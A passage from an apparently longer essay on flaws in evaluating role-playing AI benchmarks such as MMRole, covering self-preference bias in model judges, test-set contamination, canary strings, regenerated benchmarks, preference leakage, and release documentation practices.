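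*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared eight models as judges and found that GPT-4 favoured its own text, relative to human preferences, more than the other models favoured theirs. The paper suggests that judges give higher marks to familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write. This would favour GPT-4's reference answers in MMRole, and probably GPT-4 Turbo's replies as well.

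Claude 3 Opus nevertheless came first, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on all eight criteria, so self-bias did not decide first place, though there may still have been some. Suppose Claude and GPT-4 Turbo both deserve a 9 and the reference an 8, so that each model should score 9/8, or 1.125. If the judge adds half a point to anything that sounds like GPT-4, the reference gets 8.5 and GPT-4 Turbo 9.5. GPT-4 Turbo then scores 1.118 and Claude 1.059. GPT-4 Turbo's score hardly changes because the reference gets the same bonus, while the score of every unrelated model falls.

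A bonus of that size would raise GPT-4 Turbo's score relative to Claude's by about 0.06. Claude's real lead over GPT-4 Turbo would then be roughly twice the published 0.058. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's lead of 0.071 over QWen-VL-Max could also be due to the bonus. MMRole's data can't show whether GPT-4 Turbo received such a bonus, because it has no human-written test to put into the SILENCER formula.

Dai and colleagues built both the judge and MMRole-Agent from QWen-VL-Chat. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge image captions, found signs of favouritism within the Qwen family. The shared base model doesn't seem to have affected MMRole's scores much. QWen-VL-Chat finished second to last, and when new characters were scored on relevance to the picture, the trained judge gave MMRole-Agent 0.979, slightly below GPT-4's 0.988.

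### Tests closer to role-playing

A judge that gives its own replies the highest marks may simply be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's marks with trusted outside judgments of the same replies. Where none exist, other judges can serve as the comparison. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, subtracts one gap from another:

self-preference = (judge's mark for itself − its average mark for the others) − (the same gap in the other judges' marks)

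This removes both the judge's general strictness and the real quality of its replies.

Direct tests in role-playing are scarce, but *MemRole* (2026), a study of how role-playing agents use memories to make decisions, reports the figures needed for one. Three judges scored the same replies, and one of the judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, was also a tested model.

| Tested model | Claude 4.6 Opus as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge |
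|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 72.03 | 72.49 | 79.38 |
| MemRole-32B | 62.74 | 64.25 | 70.36 |
| HER-RL | 51.32 | 52.84 | 57.28 |
| MemRole-8B | 52.06 | 52.75 | 59.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.65 | 45.36 | 50.03 |

As judge, Claude scored itself 19.34 points higher than the other models on average. The gap was 18.69 points with GPT-5.5 as judge and 20.19 with DeepSeek, an average of 19.44. Claude's self-preference is the difference between 19.34 and 19.44, or −0.10, which is effectively zero. This result covers only one model, and Claude was so far ahead that a small bias towards itself could not have changed its rank. HER-RL and MemRole-8B were much closer, and their order changed with the judge, though the comparison does not show that either is related to GPT-5.5.

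*EvolvingWorld* has a more worrying setup because it tested both Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted the material from the books, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the main judge. For playing characters, Claude Sonnet gave Claude Opus 94.97 and itself 89.23, ahead of GPT-5.3 at 85.36. It may have favoured Claude models, but MemRole's other judges also put Claude Opus first. For managing the story's world, Claude Sonnet gave itself 57.5, about 15 points below GPT-5.3.

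Other kinds of conversation give mixed results. In *PieArena* (2026), where models negotiate in roles such as recruiter and candidate, judges differed by about one point in 100 when rating the reputation of their own model family. Some rated their own family more harshly, and the rankings did not change. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates customer complaints, all four judges favoured their own families most, though GPT-5 did so least strongly.

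*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of conversations about images, is the closest of these to MMRole in format. It had eleven models judge their own conversations and one another's. All eleven favoured themselves, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained 12.9 points, so self-judging can make a poor model seem adequate.

Favouritism can also change scores a great deal without changing the ranking much. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that serve simulated users, a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, yet its ranking of the agents still correlated at 0.92 with the GPT judge's. Bias doesn't change the order of models when the gaps between their scores are larger than the bias, but the gaps at the top of a ranking are often smaller.

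In the role-playing benchmark *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet originally played the user and judged the conversation in a single step. Gusev later separated the jobs, with GPT-4o Mini as the user and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as judges, so the simulated user no longer had to see the whole character profile, which real users rarely see. Averaging the two judges' scores also improved agreement with people. On 250 English samples, the correlation was 0.604 for the average, 0.554 for Claude alone and 0.517 for GPT-4o alone.

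Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in English with 4.65 out of 5, just ahead of two Llama models with 4.63. Half of its score came from its own marks. Scoring itself 0.05 points too high would have added 0.025 to its average, enough to put it in first place. GPT-4o was also a judge but finished tenth, so being a judge did not guarantee a high place.

### Separating the jobs

A benchmark builder can keep self-bias small, and measure what remains, by dividing the work as follows:

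1. Have at least three models from different developers write the material, with the same characters and scenes for each. Record who wrote every item.
2. Don't let one model write both a question and its reference answer. People should write the reference answers if there is money for it.
3. Choose a judge from a developer with no writer or tested model in the benchmark. If that is impossible, use at least three judges from different developers, and have each one score every reply without knowing who wrote it.
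4. Publish a table of scores by tested model and writer, and another by tested model and judge.
5. Have people score a sample of replies, including some in which a model answered its own questions.

The tables in step 4 make self-bias easy to calculate. In *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, three models wrote sets of questions, and each model answered every set. The table shows the reported scores as percentages.

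| Tested model | Written by GPT-5.1 | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by Qwen3-235B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.49 | 36.70 | 36.01 | 36.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.22 | 43.70 | 43.32 | 43.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.56 | 59.72 | 58.12 | 58.80 |
| Average | 45.42 | 46.71 | 45.82 | 45.98 |

A model's gain on its own questions is its score on them, minus its average and the average for that set of questions, plus the overall average. For Gemini, this is 43.70 − 43.08 − 46.71 + 45.98, or −0.11. The figure is −0.02 for GPT-5.1 and −0.52 for Qwen, so none of them gained anything. Gemini did best on its own questions, but the other two models also did best on Gemini's questions. The benchmark may show no self-bias because it follows the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which leaves less room for a writer's own mistakes in the answers.

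The choice of writer had a much larger effect in *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well 21 models judge conversations. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other models' ranks hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A builder who can use only one writer model could therefore leave it out of the ranking and still get a useful order for the rest.

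It is also wise to keep a model from judging its close relatives. Two of K-Bench's three judges were tested models, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth. A rule that no model may judge itself would still have let Sol judge Luna, and would also let GPT-4 judge GPT-4 Turbo.

Such a rule can also make scores harder to compare. In *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark of engineering diagrams, only Claude scored GPT's answers, only GPT scored Claude's, and both scored the other models' answers. If GPT is the stricter judge, Claude gets a lower score than it would from the pair. Having every judge score every reply is better, because the builder can then correct for strictness before leaving out the marks models gave themselves.

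Another option is to give the writer model less freedom. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of body movements in video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash only to fill in fixed question templates and took the answers from existing annotations. In role-playing, this would work for questions about a character's life story, such as whom Iron Man married, but not for replies that have to be funny or threatening.

A small test of this kind would not need very many judgements. Three judges scoring eleven models on MMRole's 294 questions would make 9,702 judgements, compared with 3,234 for one judge. The main weakness is that, with three writers, each cell of the first table would depend on only 98 questions. If scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error for a cell is about 0.04, so the test could detect a large self-bias but not one of 0.02.

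Crossed tables also can't show a preference that all the judges share. If every judge likes long, polite replies, a terse and rude character will lose marks in every column, and only the human scores in step 5 will reveal the bias.

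## Contamination from famous characters, published items and shared training data

A model can have an unfair advantage on a role-playing benchmark even if it neither wrote nor judged the benchmark. Its training data may include thousands of web pages about a famous character such as Iron Man, or the benchmark itself if the builder published it before the model was trained. Its developers may also have trained it on other text by the benchmark's writer model, so that it already writes the way the reference answers do. These forms of contamination leave different traces, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

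*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedies fail against it. For example, keeping a test private stops models from training on its questions, but not on the articles behind those questions or on thousands of similar questions. The paper also points out that earlier exposure is a problem only if it lets a model earn its score without using the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Remembering the films is a legitimate advantage if the benchmark claims to measure how well a model plays Iron Man, but it is contamination if the benchmark claims to measure whether a model can follow a profile. The ability to follow a profile matters more to someone who plans to write new characters.

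### Does it help to know the character?

Three studies reached different conclusions. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then put the real name back into the replies before scoring. One of their two tests was CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, in which a specially trained model scores replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the average score over five measures of how well the replies fit the character.

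| Model | Name visible | Name masked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. It came mostly from the score for the character's behaviour, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607, while the score for accurate knowledge hardly changed (3.029 to 2.986). If the name mainly helped a model remember facts, we would expect the knowledge score to fall more. In a later test, Peng and Chen had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the masked character, then added the resulting personality type to the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 2.801 to 2.975 on the characters in that test. The model had worked out the type itself, so the type can't have supplied new facts. A famous name may work partly as a cue to act more vividly, and a personality type may do the same.

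In FURINA, Wu and colleagues compared established characters with invented ones. All 12 models scored higher on the established characters in both English and Chinese, by between 0.04 and 19.02 points out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, scoring 45.46 on established English characters and 26.44 on invented ones. Reasoning before answering usually widened the gap, for example from 3.47 to 12.43 points for Qwen3-235B in English. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to rely more on prior knowledge of a character and less on the prompt.

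Jun and colleagues found almost no difference between models' scores for established and invented characters. In single-question interviews, the five models' scores for the two groups differed by at most 0.07 on a five-point scale. In longer scenes, all five models did slightly better with the invented characters, but the difference was significant only for DeepSeek-V3.2. Swapping personal details between each established profile and the most similar invented one changed scores by less than 0.2 points in interviews and by at most about one point in scenes. Human raters also saw little difference.

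### What could reconcile the results

A model can still recognise a famous character whose name is masked. Peng and Chen left the names of friends and enemies in place, so a masked Harry Potter still had friends called Ron and Hermione. In one published example, a professor asks the masked Draco Malfoy about a flying lesson that led to Potter being discovered as a Quidditch player, and the reply mentions Longbottom's Remembrall. Most models would recognise that scene without Malfoy's name. The drop in the table therefore measures how much the name itself helps, and knowing the character could help much more. Peng and Chen acknowledge that other clues remained.

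Jun and colleagues gave every character a profile, averaging about 160 facts for established characters and 135 for invented ones. A model's memory of a character helps most when the profile has gaps, and these profiles had few. The researchers warn that familiarity may matter more when profiles are short or poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote new scenes for the characters taking part, so remembering the original plot was of little use. By contrast, one of FURINA's five criteria rewards knowledge that the prompt doesn't provide.

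FURINA's result is also less solid than its 12 models and two languages suggest, because each language has only five established and five invented characters, and every model played the same ones. If the five invented English characters happened to be difficult, every model would show a gap. The scoring compares each reply with one from GPT-4.1, giving three points for a much better reply, one for a slightly better one, half a point for a tie and none for a worse one. A gap could therefore also arise because GPT-4.1 plays the invented characters better than the established ones.

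Familiarity with a character probably helps a model when the prompt leaves gaps and the scoring rewards filling them, and makes little difference otherwise. A benchmark builder could test this by writing a long and a short profile of each established character, then making two versions of each profile, one with the real names and one with every name changed, including those of friends, places and famous objects. If the explanation is right, familiarity should matter most with the short profiles. It would also help to ask the model to guess who each renamed character is, because a billionaire inventor who builds a suit of armour in captivity is still recognisable under another name.

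For a benchmark like MMRole, the easiest precaution is to report scores for its 25 invented characters separately from those for its 60 established ones. If a model does well only on the established characters, its score is weak evidence of how it would play a new one. The two groups should have equally detailed profiles, because differences in detail could also affect the scores, a problem that already makes these studies hard to compare.

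### When the test itself enters training

The release of the MMRole test can't have affected the benchmark's published ranking, because the newest general-purpose model in the ranking dates from April 2024, before Dai and colleagues made the benchmark public. The training data of models built since the release may include all 294 test samples.

Experiments in mathematics give an idea of the possible effect of contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained dozens of models from scratch on data containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test.

 

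In these 2026 experiments, scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. Further training on fresh data reduced the gain. Even a small amount of test material can raise scores if it comes late in training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added three copies of six benchmarks to a small model's fine-tuning data. Its average score was 53.27%, compared with 42.47% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. This 10.8-point difference is more than half of the improvement that 1.2 million clean examples produced.

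Memorised answers would affect MMRole differently, because it scores each reply relative to the reference. A model that recited the reference word for word would score about 1, which would raise QWen-VL-Chat's score from 0.843 but lower Claude 3 Opus's from 1.157. The warning sign would therefore be a weak model scoring close to 1, rather than an unusually high score.

Developers can search their training data for test items, but these searches can miss some. The audit in *CROP* (2026) found seven problems from a 500-problem mathematics test in the data used for one stage of training, but it could not check the data the original developer had used to train the base model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057% of model-written training documents shared a run of ten words with a benchmark. This suggests that there was little direct copying,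 but this kind of search misses reworded items, and *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that even small amounts of reworded test material can raise scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded items brought a 13-billion-parameter model up to GPT-4's level.

### Private tests, markers and dates

Keeping the test private is the most direct protection against contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does this and publishes a ranking and a few examples that are not in the test. It argues that contamination can sometimes be detected later but can't be undone. Secrecy has a serious drawback for model-written material, because outsiders can't check the dialogues for false facts, stereotypes or overly mild villains. The protection is also incomplete, since testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

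A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique piece of text that a builder adds to a benchmark. Developers can use it to filter the benchmark out of their training data, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on the benchmark. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses a 28-character marker and searches models' output for exact copies and near-copies. It puts the same marker in the public repository and on every private test item. If a model reproduces the marker and its developers never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. But developers can rarely prove that they never collected a public web page, so separate markers for the public and private parts would give clearer evidence.

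*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that markers don't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. They also get lost easily. Dai and colleagues turned 14,052 dialogues into 85,456 training samples, and a marker at the top of the original file would be missing from nearly all of them. Each dialogue would need its own copy of the marker, and even then, a model's failure to reproduce it wouldn't prove that the model had never seen the test.

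Dates give stronger evidence that a model hasn't trained on the test material. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tests how well software sorts texts by subject and genre, using 62,899 documents written by 25 models. The documents all date from November 2025 or later, after the release of every text-sorting model in the main comparison, so none of those models can have trained on them. Newer models could have, and Bommarito says that four newer language models, also tested, may have seen the first public release.

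Newly written tests can also expose contamination in old ones. In the SILENCER experiments, Yuan and colleagues found that models that showed signs of having been trained on the human-written tests did worse, relative to other models, on new model-written tests.

### Does regenerating a benchmark solve the problem?

Both SHELF and FURINA come with software that can produce a new version on demand. The new text can't be in the training data of any existing model, which is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, but the new version may still be contaminated.

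A benchmark with new wording can still repeat content that a model has trained on. In a pilot for SHELF, eight models each wrote a document for each of 600 briefs, which specified the subject, genre, audience and so on. When Bommarito split the documents randomly into training and test sets, 598 of the briefs had documents in both. Bommarito fixed this by keeping all the documents from one brief in the same set. In role-playing, the equivalent of a brief is a profile and a scene. If a builder regenerated MMRole's dialogues from the same profiles and pictures, a model trained on the old version would be tested on characters and situations from its training data. A proper refresh therefore needs new characters and scenes too.

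The sources may also stay the same. For example, a new FURINA character still meets people from published books unless the builder supplies other scenes. An agent with web access could also look up the character or the benchmark during the test. Angulo and colleagues treat such lookups as a separate kind of contamination because they depend on how someone runs the test, and no choice of test items can prevent them.

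Scores from the old and new versions are also hard to compare. Bommarito changed both the prompts and the quality checks between SHELF's two generations, and documents in the newer one repeated their genre's name 81% less often. A builder who regenerates a role-playing benchmark should run several older models on both versions to find out whether a lower score means a harder test or a worse model.

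The hardest problem is that a developer can use the software that generated a benchmark to produce training data. Angulo and colleagues recommend comparing a model's scores on old and regenerated items to find out whether it has merely learned a familiar pattern. This works if the model learned the old items, but a model trained on thousands of samples from the same software may do equally well on both.

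### Skill or style in MMRole-Agent

MMRole-Agent is one such model. Dai and colleagues made it by training QWen-VL-Chat on the 85,456 samples, which came from the same GPT-4 pipeline as the test. The table compares MMRole-Agent with QWen-VL-Chat, whose scores cover familiar and new characters together.

| Model | Overall | Fluency | Personality | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWen-VL-Chat, before training | 0.843 | 0.954 | 0.778 | 0.785 |
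| MMRole-Agent, familiar characters | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.012 | 0.997 |
| MMRole-Agent, new characters | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.962 |

Dai and colleagues take the small difference between familiar and new characters (0.018) as evidence that the model generalises well. It does show that most of the gain doesn't depend on having seen the character before. But GPT-4 also wrote the dialogues and reference answers for the new characters, in the same format, so the difference doesn't measure how much the model benefits from familiarity with GPT-4's writing.

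Some of MMRole-Agent's gain must be skill, because a model couldn't work out what is in a picture by imitating GPT-4's phrasing. GPT-4 gave MMRole-Agent's single comments about new characters' pictures 1.045 for relevance when MMRole-Agent could see the picture and 0.419 when it couldn't.

Other results are also consistent with MMRole-Agent imitating GPT-4. Its averages on the eight criteria all lie between 0.987 and 1.000, a narrower range than any other model's, and 1 is the score for matching GPT-4's reference. It also learned quickly, scoring 0.967 after a single pass through a tenth of the data and 0.989 after a single pass through all of it. The model could have learned either a general habit of staying in character or a writing style that quickly, so the speed alone doesn't show which it learned. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that training mainly on GPT-4's text keeps the model from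 surpassing GPT-4.

The judge probably adds to the uncertainty, because it learned to score from GPT-4. The human check of its scores covered only the ten general-purpose models, so it can't show whether people would rate MMRole-Agent's replies as highly as the judge did.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a judge gives a model higher scores because that model was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. Unlike self-bias, preference leakage can favour a model from a different developer.

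The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the original three models judge these "students" against one another. If the student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average win rate is 50%. Its win rate when its own teacher judges is 10 points above that average, or 20% higher. The preference leakage score is the average of this 20% and the corresponding figure for Gemini's student.

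For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The last result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because the measure only compares judges with each other and wouldn't detect a bias they share.

The effect weakened as the relationship between the writer of the training data and the judge became more distant.

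| Relationship between writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

MMRole-Agent is near the top of this scale because GPT-4 wrote its training data and its judge learned from GPT-4's ratings. The agent also learned by imitating the dialogues, the method that caused the most leakage. Training on the writer's preferences between pairs of answers reduced the score to 5.2%. Mixing in other data also reduced it, in proportion to the amount added, but there was no safe threshold.

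Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style while keeping their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing. SHELF's results are consistent with this. GPT and other OpenAI models wrote 68.4% of its test documents, but Bommarito found no consistent tendency for models to sort documents from their own family more accurately. Deciding whether a text is about law or medicine depends much less on taste than judging whether Li Bai has the right tone.

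A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up the teacher's values as well as its style. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that students took on their teachers' value preferences even though they trained only on ordinary tasks the teachers had labelled. A model trained on GPT-4's dialogues could therefore also learn to make Thanos too gentle, and comparing its answers with a reference that has the same fault would not reveal the problem.

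### Separating the gain from the style

Preference leakage is hard to spot by reading. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the judges did little better than guessing at recognising their own students' answers, while a small program trained for the task identified the student 82.4% of the time. A builder could train a similar program to measure how closely MMRole-Agent's replies resemble GPT-4's.

Comparison with an unrelated judge is a more direct check. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares how strongly a judge prefers a student from its own family over another student with the preference of a control judge from neither student's family. The method reports a bias only if the difference is in the expected direction and too large to explain by chance. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge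 for training and another for the final evaluation, but notes that this does not show what data the models were originally trained on.

Correcting the judge afterwards is less reliable. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on answers that people had already compared, and found that it wrongly preferred its students 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Warning the judge about the bias didn't help, and neither did rewording the answers, despite the earlier result on style.

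To measure the writer's share of MMRole-Agent's gain, someone would have to train a second copy of QWen-VL-Chat on role-playing dialogues by another model, such as Claude, and give both copies tests by both writers. An unrelated judge would mark the replies out of ten without seeing the references. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Training dialogues by | Test by GPT-4 | Test by Claude |
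|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Claude | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The average score is 7.85 when the training and test data have the same writer and 7.35 when they have different writers. Training adds 0.95 points that carry over to another writer's test and 0.5 points that depend on having the same writer, so about two thirds of the gain carries over. Some of that two thirds may still come from habits that GPT-4 and Claude share, and only a human-written test could remove their effect.

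Nobody has published this comparison for MMRole-Agent. Its improvement of 0.151 over QWen-VL-Chat is large enough that at least part of it is probably real. Its lead of 0.014 over InternVL-Chat-V1.5, which did not train on MMRole's dialogues, is too small to trust.

### What a release should document

Developers may not reveal what a tested model was trained on, but benchmark builders can make it much easier to find out whether its score is suspect. Most of the information needed is available only while the benchmark is being built.

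| What to record | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Writer model, exact version and date for every item | Whether a tested or judge model is a relative, and which models are older than the item |
| Complete prompts and settings | Whether a fault comes from the instructions |
| Source pages and the dates on which the builder saved them | Whether a fact was in the source, and whether a model may have read it |
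| Text before and after human editing | What people corrected, and how much of the writer's style remains |
| Rejected items and the reasons | Whether the filters removed certain kinds of character or reply |
| Profile and scene behind every dialogue | Whether training and test items are near-copies |

SHELF shows why such records are useful. Its documents often repeated their topic words, which made them easier to sort. Bommarito traced this to the prompt, which paraphrased the genre and subject but gave the topics exactly as they appeared in the catalogue. Without a record of the prompt, the repetition would have looked like a habit of the models. Telling the models to avoid using the topic words as labels reduced the repetition from 82.2% to 4.4% for one writer model and from 61.5% to 23.1% for another.

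Rejected items can reveal faults in the checks. The first version of a check for documents that gave away their own label flagged 15% to 20% of documents, mostly by mistake, because it also flagged ordinary uses of words that can reveal a label. One writer model also returned no document in 14.6% of calls, mostly when the prompt asked for a short text. In a role-playing benchmark, the same failure could remove terse characters without anyone noticing.

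Records of how a text was generated are hard to add later. The 42,532 older documents in SHELF have no stored briefs, so Bommarito can guarantee only for the newer ones that no brief has versions in both the training and test sets. MMRole's prompts are public, and the paper gives dated versions for the general-purpose models it tested, but it identifies the model that wrote the text only as GPT-4, a name that covers several versions.

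Anyone who publishes a score should also document the test run. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form that records which groups of items the score includes, how much effort the evaluators put into getting the model's best performance, which kinds of contamination they controlled for, and whether they regenerated any items. Evaluators may answer "unknown". In their audit of model releases and evaluation papers, Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of documents reported the effort, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination in their scheme. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the 13% figure is approximate.

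One drawback of full documentation is that developers can use the published prompts to generate practice material. A builder can publish the prompts and a sample of items immediately, keep the test characters private, and release everything else when a new version replaces the test. Even then, for rejected profiles of real people, the builder should publish only the number of profiles and the reasons for rejection, because the false claims in them could otherwise end up in the next model's training data.
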